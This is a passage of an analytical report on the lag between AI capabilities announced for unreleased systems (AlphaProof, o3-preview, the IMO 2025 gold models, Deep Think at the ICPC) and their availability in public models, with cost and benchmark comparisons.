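DeepMind's own comparison from that month is the most direct evidence. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version of Nexus on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it solved nine. They then tried simpler systems on those nine. AlphaProof alone solved none. A basic program that let Gemini 3.1 Pro write Lean code, read the error messages and try again solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest. Two smaller Gemini models in the same kind of program solved none, so success depended on the strength of the general model.

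The comparison wasn't entirely fair to AlphaProof, because the team ran it with ordinary search and without the test-time reinforcement learning it had needed for all three of its olympiad solutions. But the team also chose the nine problems because a system containing AlphaProof had solved them, which should have favoured it. Adding AlphaProof to the basic program made no clear difference on four of the six problems plotted and lowered the cost on the other two. It was still useful as a tool, at about $60 a problem, but a general model could do most of the work without it.

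Twenty-two months after the announcement, DeepMind was using AlphaProof as an optional component of its own research software, and the case still had no release interval. The July 2025 scores alone don't end the matching interval, because at least one of the models, OpenAI's, was also unreleased. By May 2026, anyone with access to Gemini 3.1 Pro and some programming skill could in principle have done better than AlphaProof's ordinary search on the Erdős problems.

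An announced result from a specialised system is therefore weak evidence that a product will follow. In July 2024 AlphaProof gave DeepMind a capability that no public system had, and estimates of the hidden frontier for that date should include it. But DeepMind had to translate millions of statements, train a separate network and spend days on each hard problem to get that capability. The public may get the same capability from a general model that someone else improves for other reasons, and by then the original system may no longer be worth releasing.

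## OpenAI's o3: reasoning scores in December 2024, a different model in April 2025

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI ended its "12 Days of OpenAI" launch events by announcing test scores for o3. Like its predecessor o1, o3 was a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate work before it answers. The public couldn't use it, but safety researchers could apply for access until 10 January. *Live blog* (Willison, 2024) reported this deadline and quoted Altman's plan to launch a smaller model, o3-mini, around the end of January, "and full o3 shortly after that".

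| Test | Subject | Earlier score | o3 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 83.3% (o1) | 96.7% | OpenAI |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 78.0% (o1) | 87.7% | OpenAI |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (a rating) | 1891 (o1) | 2727 | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath | Very hard unpublished mathematics | under 2% (any public model) | over 25% | OpenAI |
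| ARC-AGI-1 | Visual puzzles | 32% (o1) | 75.7% and 87.5% | ARC Prize |

Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said the company had reached the FrontierMath figure internally with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Only the ARC scores were verified by an outside body, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC tests. ARC Prize tested o3 on unpublished puzzles, and its president, Greg Kamradt, presented the results at the event.

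### The ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure how well a system can learn something new. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues explain in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. A solver gets two attempts, and a single wrong cell makes an attempt fail.

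In one puzzle, the rule is to draw a line between single blue squares and turn blue every rectangle the line crosses. Willison found the rule obvious (*OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, 2024), but o3 got the puzzle wrong even with the larger amount of compute.

Two people who tried ARC Prize's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York University study in which the average paid online worker solved 77% of a public set. o3 faced different puzzles, so the comparison is rough, but its 87.5% is probably better than an average worker would score and worse than a careful one would.

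o3's result was a large jump from the 5% that OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored earlier in 2024, but programs built for the puzzles had come much closer. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a large combination of low-compute entries to its competition could score 81% on the private puzzles. o3 was the first general model to do this well.

o3 was a general model, but OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of its 400 puzzles. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for people to learn from, so this wasn't cheating. Still, the score partly reflected preparation for this kind of test, and ARC Prize had no version of o3 without that preparation to compare it with.

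### Six attempts or 1,024

ARC Prize tested o3 in two configurations, at OpenAI's direction. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. According to ARC Prize, the second configuration used about 172 times as much compute as the first.

The token counts show where the extra compute went. Over the 100 unpublished puzzles, o3 used 33.5 million tokens in the smaller run and 5.7 billion in the larger one. Per attempt, that is

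33.5 million ÷ (100 × 6) ≈ 56,000 tokens and 5.7 billion ÷ (100 × 1,024) ≈ 56,000 tokens.

So o3 reasoned for the same length in each attempt, and the larger run had more attempts. The larger run scored 12 points higher, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

Since ARC accepts only two answers, the system also had to choose among its 1,024 attempts. ARC Prize didn't report how it chose, but a common method is to submit the two most frequent answers. If the correct grid comes up in 15% of attempts and no wrong grid in more than 5%, six attempts will produce the correct grid two or more times only about 22% of the time, so the choice is often a guess. With 1,024 attempts, the correct grid appears about 154 times and any wrong one at most about 51 times, so the correct grid is almost always among the two submitted. But if two wrong grids are each more common than the right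 one, more attempts make failure more likely. That would explain why o3 could still miss some easy puzzles after 1,024 tries.

Chollet suggested in ARC Prize's report that o3 probably searches through many possible lines of reasoning, guided by another model that rates them, and that this search was why a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens. He said that he was speculating. The token counts fit a simpler account, in which o3 produces 1,024 separate pieces of reasoning of ordinary length, although it may do some searching within each one.

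### Three estimates of the cost

OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so it had no price. ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens used by another model's price, and it changed which model it used twice. In December 2024 it published a cost of $6,677 for six attempts at each of the 400 public puzzles. That run used 111 million tokens, which works out to about $60 per million. OpenAI withheld the cost of the larger run then.

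In March 2025 ARC Prize began basing its cost estimate on the price of OpenAI's expensive o1-pro. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reported that the estimate for the larger run had risen from around $3,000 a puzzle to nearer $30,000. On 10 December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the price of o3-pro, a slower and more capable version of the released o3, for which OpenAI charged $80 per million tokens.

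| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Six attempts at a puzzle | 1,024 attempts at a puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | about $27 | $4,560 |

Every row has the same number of tokens. The estimates changed tenfold in three months because ARC Prize revised its guess about what OpenAI would charge, and they are weak evidence of what OpenAI spent on computers. ARC Prize's own table still mixes two of the prices. It lists $167 a puzzle for six attempts at the public set, but the current price would give about $22.

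At the time, ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle, while even the cheaper configuration of o3 cost several times as much. Chollet expected the cost to fall quickly and advised readers to plan for such systems competing with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released a model called o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days after the announcement. It confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different model from the one tested in December, which ARC Prize has since called o3-preview.

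ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists what OpenAI said had changed. The released model could take images as input, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other product uses. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, although its training data probably included some, since they are all over the internet. It also used less test-time compute than o3-preview, and OpenAI said users shouldn't expect the same results.

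The new model had three settings for how long it reasoned. On the same 100 unpublished puzzles, it scored 41% at the low setting and 53% at medium. At medium it did not answer seven puzzles, which ARC Prize marked as wrong. If it had solved those seven at the same rate as the rest, it would have scored about 57%, still far below 75.7%.

The high setting produced no usable score. The model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, often because it ran out of time, and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. The puzzles it answered first tended to be the easy ones, so the 82% is not comparable with December's results. ARC Prize therefore left the high setting off its leaderboard and described such partial scores as an upper bound at best.

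Having fewer attempts probably explains only part of the drop. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that across ARC systems a tenfold increase in cost goes with a gain of about 15 points. On that estimate, cutting o3-preview from six attempts to one would have lowered its score by about 12 points, to about 64%. The released model at medium scored 11 points lower still. This calculation is rough because the released model may also have reasoned for less time in each attempt. The lost ARC training and the tuning for chat could easily have mattered too, and OpenAI published no test that would separate these effects.

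The released o3 still scored far above the 32% of o1, which people could already use, and ARC Prize called o3's medium setting the strongest public model it had tested. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from March 2025, o3 scored under 3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* cited the results as a reason to treat scores from unpublished models with caution.

### FrontierMath: 25%, then 10%

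FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems written for Epoch AI, a research institute. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch tested the released o3 and published its result on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10%, below the 25% that Chen had announced.

OpenAI's December chart included a lower score that matches Epoch's, BusinessGhana reported, but the company emphasised the higher one. The difference could have come from OpenAI using more compute or a better internal scaffold, or from Epoch using an updated version of the problem set. The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the production o3 for cost, speed and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

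Outsiders know how many attempts and tokens each ARC score took, but OpenAI gave no such figures for FrontierMath, so they can't tell how much each cause contributed. Even an accurate score is hard to interpret when the problems are secret. The post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that some of the problems turned out to be unexpectedly easy for AI, and that readers who can't see them can't tell whether a higher score comes from deeper mathematics or from solving more of the easy ones.

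OpenAI had also paid for the test. Mathematicians who had written problems for it learned how closely the company was involved after the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has the problems and solutions for all but 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch was still finalising that set of 50 when it published the explanation, after OpenAI had announced its score.

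Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before launching FrontierMath in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Epoch acknowledged that many contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's role, although its contract would have allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that "we should have pushed harder" to be open about the partnership. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

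There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer can gain from having the solutions without training on them. It can try several scaffolds or settings, mark the answers, and report the combination that did best. Epoch's result of 10% doesn't show whether this happened, because Epoch tested a different model. The 25% figure therefore depends on OpenAI's own report, even though an independent institute created the test.

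The arrangement did allow Epoch to test any model on the problems and publish the results, and Epoch published a score that embarrassed its sponsor.

### How long the public waited for the ARC score

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, and ARC Prize verified that it scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 a puzzle. *GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025) quotes ARC Prize's post, which compares this with a score of 88% at about $4,500 a puzzle a year earlier and calls the change an efficiency improvement of about 390 times. A released model therefore matched the 87.5% score within 356 days of its announcement. That limit is 239 days longer than the wait for a product called o3.

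The interval may have been slightly shorter, because *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview had also scored 87.5% by 18 November. However, a preview isn't necessarily open to the public.

The score of 75.7% took slightly less time to match. Two outside developers had passed it by the same date with scaffolds that use public models to propose rules, test them on a puzzle's example grids and revise them. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports scores of 79.6% at $8.42 a puzzle and 77.1% at an estimated $2.56. The first scaffold used xAI's Grok-4 model, which scored 66.7% without it.

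The figure of 390 times depends on an estimate of o3-preview's price that ARC Prize had adopted only the day before. The ratio would be about 290 with ARC Prize's first price and about 2,900 with the price it used from March to December. It is large at all three prices, but the exact figure is unreliable.

Vahdati and colleagues argue that the fall in cost largely reflects fewer parallel attempts rather than more efficient reasoning. Token prices support the claim about fewer attempts. At OpenAI's price of $168 per million output tokens, $11.64 buys at most about 69,000 tokens, little more than o3-preview used in one of its 1,024 attempts, though the price may not reflect all the computation behind an answer. But when OpenAI cut o3-preview's attempts in December 2024, the score fell to 75.7%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher than that for less than half the cost, so the model itself had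 improved, whether or not the improvement counts as more efficient reasoning.

Costs kept falling in 2026. The later figures in this table are from Vahdati and colleagues' survey, which covers results up to February.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts (December 2024) | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3-preview, six attempts (December 2024) | 75.7% | about $27 |
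| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (by February 2026) | 96.0% | $7.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (by February 2026) | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (by February 2026) | 84.7% | $0.17 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the larger o3-preview run at about 1/2,400 of its estimated cost, and for less than the $5 that ARC Prize had paid people. By July, the best scores were close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records 97.5% for that model but gives no cost per puzzle. In October, AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI-1 Verified* listed three models at 98.5%, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, which costs $3.75 per million output tokens.

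Newer models may owe some of this to familiarity with the puzzles. ARC Prize sends each puzzle as rows of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think still referred to the numbers by ARC's colours for them, so it had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. They couldn't say how much this helped. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on ARC puzzles too, so it's not clear that the comparison is unfair to it. Scores on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 also suggest real progress. In December 2024 Chollet expected that o3-preview might score under 30% on them even with high compute, and a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 a puzzle.

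### Whether the preview was misleading

The December presentation was a misleading guide to OpenAI's next product. Altman said "full o3" would follow soon after January, but OpenAI released a different model in April, and it did much worse on both tests that outsiders repeated. OpenAI had given some warning, since Chen mentioned aggressive compute settings and ARC Prize published the number of attempts. A careful viewer could have guessed that the product wouldn't make 1,024 attempts at every question. But the product also did worse than the six-attempt run, when the same viewer would reasonably have expected it to do about as well.

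The ARC score was an accurate, even slightly low, forecast of what people could buy a year later. This judgment relies partly on hindsight, because nothing in the December figures indicated that the wait would be one year rather than three. ARC is also the test with the best cost records. It is much harder to tell when a product people could buy matched the FrontierMath score, because Epoch changed the problems and OpenAI didn't disclose the compute.

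In December 2024 OpenAI seems to have been ahead of the public in the model itself as well as in the money it could spend on running it, so expense doesn't explain the whole year. By ARC Prize's current estimate, the six-attempt run cost about $27 a puzzle, or $2,680 for all 100. Many companies and some individuals could have paid that, but they had no way to buy such a run. The released o3 didn't match it at either setting with a usable score, and the scaffolds that eventually did relied on newer models such as Grok-4.

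## Gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental model had solved the first five of the six problems at that month's olympiad, for 35 points out of 42. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score, on the same five problems, for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini models reason at length before answering. Both systems read the official problem statements, wrote their proofs in ordinary language and worked within the contestants' two 4.5-hour sessions, without internet access or tools such as Lean. A year earlier AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems and had then worked for days.

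The cutoff for gold was 35 points, exactly what the AI systems scored. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that 67 of the 630 contestants won gold medals. Only 26 of them scored higher than the AI systems, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), so the other 41 also scored 35. Losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver. The cutoff varies from year to year, and Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes that full marks on four problems were enough for gold in three of the previous ten olympiads.

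### Who graded the proofs

OpenAI hired three former medallists from outside the company to grade its proofs. Wei also checked the proofs by hand, he said in Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. He called their style "a little atrocious". The team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs to make them more readable, but published the originals so that outsiders could see what the model had written.

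Google's score had stronger support. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions by the same criteria they use for contestants' work. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points. The review covered only the answers, not the system or process that produced them.

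Some coordinators doubted that any company's solutions had gone through official marking. One wrote in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that coordinators normally settle marks using confidential marking schemes, input from team leaders and discussion among themselves, but that at the closing party AI company representatives walked around with laptops and asked coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. A volunteer grader wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best". Neither post names the company with the laptops. Dolinar's statement gives Google's score more support than the opinion of a few individuals would, but outsiders don't know how closely the marking followed the usual procedure.

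There is much less doubt that the proofs are correct. Both companies posted them, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares them with a reference solution and describes them as free of logical gaps.

### The dispute over timing

According to the volunteer grader, OpenAI announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. The grader thought the students deserved the attention for much longer. Other companies then rushed to announce their own results, and most media coverage of the olympiad was about AI.

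Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, a post that takes its title from Google's, quotes Google DeepMind and OpenAI on how long they were asked to wait before announcing their results. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the olympiad's board had originally asked all AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and nobody had asked it to wait longer.

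Both accounts could be true, because Google seems to have taken part officially and OpenAI didn't. About two months earlier, the olympiad had invited OpenAI to enter a Lean version of the contest. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language. Brown said nobody had offered it a natural-language option.

The argument was mostly about manners, but it is also relevant to interpreting the date of an announced result. A company that expects a rival to publish has reason to announce as soon as it can, possibly long before it has a product ready. The interval between announcement and release will then be longer than if the company had waited, even though the product comes out on the same day.

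### What the teams disclosed about their methods

OpenAI's core team had three members: Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu. Wei said the ideas started to come together about six months before the interview, and the final push took a couple of months. Around two months before the contest, Brown offered to bet a colleague that the model would win gold. The colleague thought it had no chance and would have accepted odds of two to one, but chose not to bet against his own company's team. If these recollections are accurate, OpenAI announced the result soon after it had the capability.

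The team's main advance was in reinforcement learning on tasks whose results are hard to check. If a problem has a numerical answer, software can compare the model's answer with the right one and reward a match. But a proof can run to ten pages, and a single false step can invalidate it, so training needs some way to judge the whole argument. Hsu said the project had produced methods for grading such outputs, but the team gave few details about these methods.

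Late in the project the team also increased test-time compute. Hsu said the gains were surprising, and that gold seemed achievable after Wei graded the results on an internal test. Brown said the system had a "multi-agent component", which let the team use more computation in parallel, but he wouldn't describe it in detail.

The contest's time limit is less informative when a developer can run many copies of a model at once. A student has 4.5 hours for three problems, while 100 copies of a model running for the same period do 450 hours of work in total. OpenAI didn't disclose how many copies it ran or what they cost. "No tools" means that the model had no search engine, calculator or proof checker, but several copies may still have contributed to each proof.

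Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", The Decoder reported in July. He said the same reinforcement learning system had produced two other results that week: ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and an entry in a programming contest that narrowly lost to a human. ChatGPT agent ran on an earlier version of the system, built on an older base model, so customers already had part of the method in a weaker form when OpenAI announced the olympiad score.

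Google prepared its model more directly for the contest. Luong and Lockhart say the team gave it extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, access to a selected collection of good solutions, and general hints on approaching olympiad problems. The model also used what Google calls parallel thinking, exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them before answering. Google didn't disclose how much computation it used either.

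### How hard the five problems were

Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale called MOHS. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 Chen rated the five that the AI systems solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50. Epoch AI argued that little could be learned from the scores, because earlier systems could already solve some problems as hard as those five, and no system had solved one nearly as hard as the sixth. A year earlier, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40, so the 2025 scores don't show that general models had overtaken it on hard problems.

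Problem 1, the easiest for people, shows where the models had more difficulty. For a whole number *n* of at least 3, the points (*a*, *b*) with positive whole coordinates and *a* + *b* ≤ *n* + 1 form a triangle. The solver must cover all these points with *n* different lines. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle, and the task is to find how many of the *n* lines can be sunny.

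A person can solve it by noticing that, when *n* is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. There are 3(*n* − 1) points on the edge of the triangle, and a line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the *n* lines would cover at most 2*n* edge points, and

2*n* < 3(*n* − 1) whenever *n* > 3.

Removing the line along the side, which isn't sunny, leaves the same problem for *n* − 1. Repeating this reduces every case to *n* = 3, with only six points to check. Epoch AI found that both unreleased models reached this reduction through paragraphs of algebra, and suggested that they lack the spatial intuition that makes it obvious to people.

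Only six contestants fully solved problem 6. Another 55 earned partial credit, and about 90% of all contestants scored zero. OpenAI's model gave "no answer" after the team had used a lot of computation on the problem. This was a useful failure because mathematicians had complained to Brown that earlier models produced convincing wrong proofs, which they had to read closely to find the mistake. A Stanford professor had sent him the same unsolved problem after each release of a reasoning model. The new model couldn't solve it either, but it was the first to respond that it couldn't.

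Epoch AI considered reliability the real achievement. Each company submitted one solution per problem, and all five of its solutions were complete. Public models could sometimes solve problems of this difficulty, but a user would have received many bad proofs along with the good ones.

### What public models scored

MathArena, a project run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on new competitions before the problems can enter their training data. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) describe in *MathArena* how the project tested several public models on the 2025 olympiad. Each model wrote 32 proofs for every problem and then judged them in a knockout tournament, comparing two at a time and keeping the better one. Two human judges independently graded the winner. The researchers repeated the process four times and averaged the scores.

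Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model available at the time of the contest, scored 13.3 points (31.6%). GPT-5 later scored 16. Both were below the 19 points needed for a bronze medal. The table shows the average points for each problem, out of 7, beside Chen's difficulty ratings.

| Problem | Difficulty rating | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | The two unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 7 |
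| 2, geometry | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3, number theory | 25 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 4, number theory | 15 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 5, algebra | 15 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 6, combinatorics | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Total | | 13.3 | 16.0 | 35 |

Much of the gap comes from the two problems that involve geometry, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored one point out of 14. It averaged 5 out of 7 on problem 3, which Chen rated the hardest of the five.

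These scores already include a fair amount of test-time compute. One run of Gemini 2.5 Pro through all six problems cost about $108. A judge who looked at some of the 32 proofs before selection estimated that the models would have scored under 10%, or about four points, without the selection step. So selecting from 32 attempts may have tripled Gemini's score without any change to the model, even though the model did the selecting itself.

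### The same models in a better scaffold

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) got much better results from the same public models. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems using a scaffold that has the model check and repair its own proofs.

The scaffold first prompts the model for a rigorous proof, or for partial results if it can't find a complete one. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request, and it almost always used all of them at this step without finishing a problem. The scaffold therefore sends a second request to review and improve the work, which gives the model another full allowance. Huang and Yang consistently saw better solutions after the second request.

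The model then gets new instructions to act as a verifier. It checks the proof line by line, under instructions not to fix anything, and lists every fault as either a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a gap in the justification. It can review this list and delete any faults it reported wrongly. The scaffold then sends the list back with the proof for correction, and the proof is checked again. The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes five checks, and rejects one that repeatedly shows serious faults. Even a proof that never needs correction takes seven requests: one to write it, one to improve it and five to check it. With Gemini, that allows up to about 229,000 tokens of reasoning. Huang and Yang ran the procedure several times if necessary.

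Suppose the verifier overlooks a certain flaw in 20% of checks. If the checks are independent, the flaw survives all five with probability

0.2^5 ≈ 0.0003.

The same rule can also reject correct proofs. If the verifier wrongly faults a correct proof in 10% of checks, the proof passes all five only 0.9^5, or about 59%, of the time. Otherwise, the scaffold needs another round. The larger weakness is that the same model does all the checks, so they may not be independent. If it tends to miss some kind of error, five checks are little more likely to catch that error than one. Huang and Yang say their verifier seldom misses critical errors, but they base this on experience and give no measured rate.

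A commenter on the coordinator's post noted that the researchers had given the model hints in an early version of the work, such as to use induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. Those are the two problems on which Gemini had scored almost nothing. In August, Epoch AI pointed out that nobody had independently verified the result.

The best evidence that the scaffold works comes from another contest, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. It took place after Huang and Yang had published their code, so they couldn't have written hints for its problems. MathArena ran the scaffold with Gemini 2.5 Pro on this contest and got a score of 94.5%, which would have ranked third among 434 human participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7% and would have ranked 92nd. This contest requires more knowledge than the olympiad and its problems differ, but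 the result makes it quite believable that the scaffold also worked on the olympiad.

The different scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 olympiad show how much depended on the way people ran it.

| How people ran Gemini 2.5 Pro | Share of points |
|---|---|
| One proof per problem | probably under 10% |
| Best of 32 proofs, chosen by the model | 31.6% |
| Repeated checking and correction | about 83%, if all five proofs earned full marks |

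Part of the gap between public and unreleased AI systems in July 2025 therefore came from software and computation, which a skilled outsider could supply. By 1 October, the date of Huang and Yang's later version, outsiders had reported solving the same number of problems with three public models. That puts the time needed to match the companies at no more than 74 days for people able to run such a scaffold, although the companies' results were much better graded.

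The unreleased models may still have been better than the public ones. The contest had five problems of moderate difficulty and one that every system failed, so it couldn't distinguish a model that barely solved the five from one that could have solved something much harder. The cost of each approach might have distinguished them, but the companies didn't publish their costs.

### OpenAI's releases after the olympiad

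OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 19 days after Wei's announcement. Altman told journalists that it felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Fortune, 2025). The company had warned that GPT-5 wouldn't have the olympiad capability, and Hsu said of the new methods, "It's not in GPT‑5". MathArena's test supported the warning.

She and her colleagues gave technical reasons for the delay. Brown said that OpenAI still had to build the methods into its general models. He also wanted to let mathematicians use the olympiad model itself, but at the time of the interview the company was still working out how.

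Tworek said in July that a public release was possible by the end of the year. In November he promised a "much better version" in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. He said that public releases now had to be highly polished, and that the model would fix only some of the limitations of current systems. The July proofs were written in clipped, barely grammatical sentences, which suggests that polish was a real obstacle for a consumer product, though probably a small one for mathematicians.

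It is unclear which release, if any, was the successor that Tworek meant. GPT-5.2 Pro came out in December 2025, which fits his timing, but the date alone doesn't show that it was developed from the olympiad model. OpenAI was still preparing the model in November, so the release interval was at least about four months, but its end date is uncertain.

Companies may also have built scaffolds like Huang and Yang's into their products. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a later OpenAI product, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, as several models combined in one framework that users can't inspect. If a company builds the checking and repairing into its product, subscribers benefit without writing any software, but it becomes harder to tell whether a better score came from a better model.

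### A faster Deep Think for the public

Google released a version of Deep Think on 1 August 2025, 11 days after announcing its gold-medal score. Willison (2025) notes in *Deep Think in the Gemini app* that it was available only to subscribers to Google's Ultra plan, which cost $250 a month. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* described it as a variation of the olympiad model, which took hours to work through complex problems. The public version was faster and more practical for daily use, and it reached bronze level on the 2025 problems in Google's own evaluation.

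TechRepublic's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Is Google’s Most Advanced AI Model to Date* gives the subscriber version's score as 60.7%, or about 25.5 points, nearly twice Gemini 2.5 Pro's in the same comparison. Subscribers got a large improvement almost at once, but their version still scored almost ten points below the announced result. Google gave the full version to a small group of mathematicians and academics.

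Google stated on the day of release that its product was weaker than the olympiad model, and by how much. OpenAI had been less open about o3, whose released version kept the name but lost much of the performance. If the August version of Google's product counts as the successor, the release interval was 11 days, but the matching interval continued after that release.

### A programming final in September

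Deep Think's next public test was the International Collegiate Programming Contest, in which university teams have five hours to write programs that solve a set of difficult problems. Only completely correct programs count, and time breaks ties. At the 2025 final, in Baku on 4 September, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems. Lin and Cheng (2025) calculate in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it would have come second among the 139 teams.

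Gemini worked online under the organisers' guidance, starting ten minutes after the students, and solved eight problems within 45 minutes. Several agents, or copies of the model, proposed programs, tested them and improved them using all the attempts. The tests gave the system feedback it hadn't had at the olympiad, because a program that fails a test is certainly wrong.

Gemini also solved problem C, which no university team managed. The task was to open and close ducts in a network so that liquid filled a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Ducts could be partly open, so there were infinitely many possible settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a number for how much to favour it. Once those numbers are fixed, a standard method called dynamic programming finds the best duct settings. Gemini then used the minimax theorem to turn the original problem into a search for the numbers that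 restrict the flow most. A graph of the flow against those numbers is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which a program can find by repeatedly discarding part of the range.

The organisers confirmed that the solutions were complete and accepted but, as at the olympiad, didn't validate the system that produced them. When the result was announced on 17 September, Ultra subscribers could still use only what Google called a lightweight version of Deep Think. Lin and Cheng give no contest score for that version, so the result shows that a gap between the released and unreleased systems persisted two months after the olympiad, but not how large it was in programming.

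### Cheap gold on the 2026 problems

By the next olympiad, a model whose weights anyone can download may have been able to achieve a gold-level score. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, ran several models on the 2026 problems soon after the contest. Its *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports a gold-level score for a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. The models had no Lean material or other background on the problems, and the testers checked that none had used a web browser.

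The 12 cents cover only the best run, not the other attempts or the effort of getting the tools to work. Still, a hundred runs at that price would cost $12. MathArena paid about nine times as much for one pass of Gemini 2.5 Pro through the 2025 problems, and that pass earned 13 points.

But the scoring was more generous than in 2025. The testers ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, whereas OpenAI and Google had each submitted a single solution. The volunteer grader from 2025 also warned that the exam varies too much from year to year for a precise comparison. The DeepSeek result is decent evidence that a cheap public model could write gold-level proofs in 2026, but a user who asked for one proof per problem might well have scored lower.

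## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted model measured by outsiders in spring 2026

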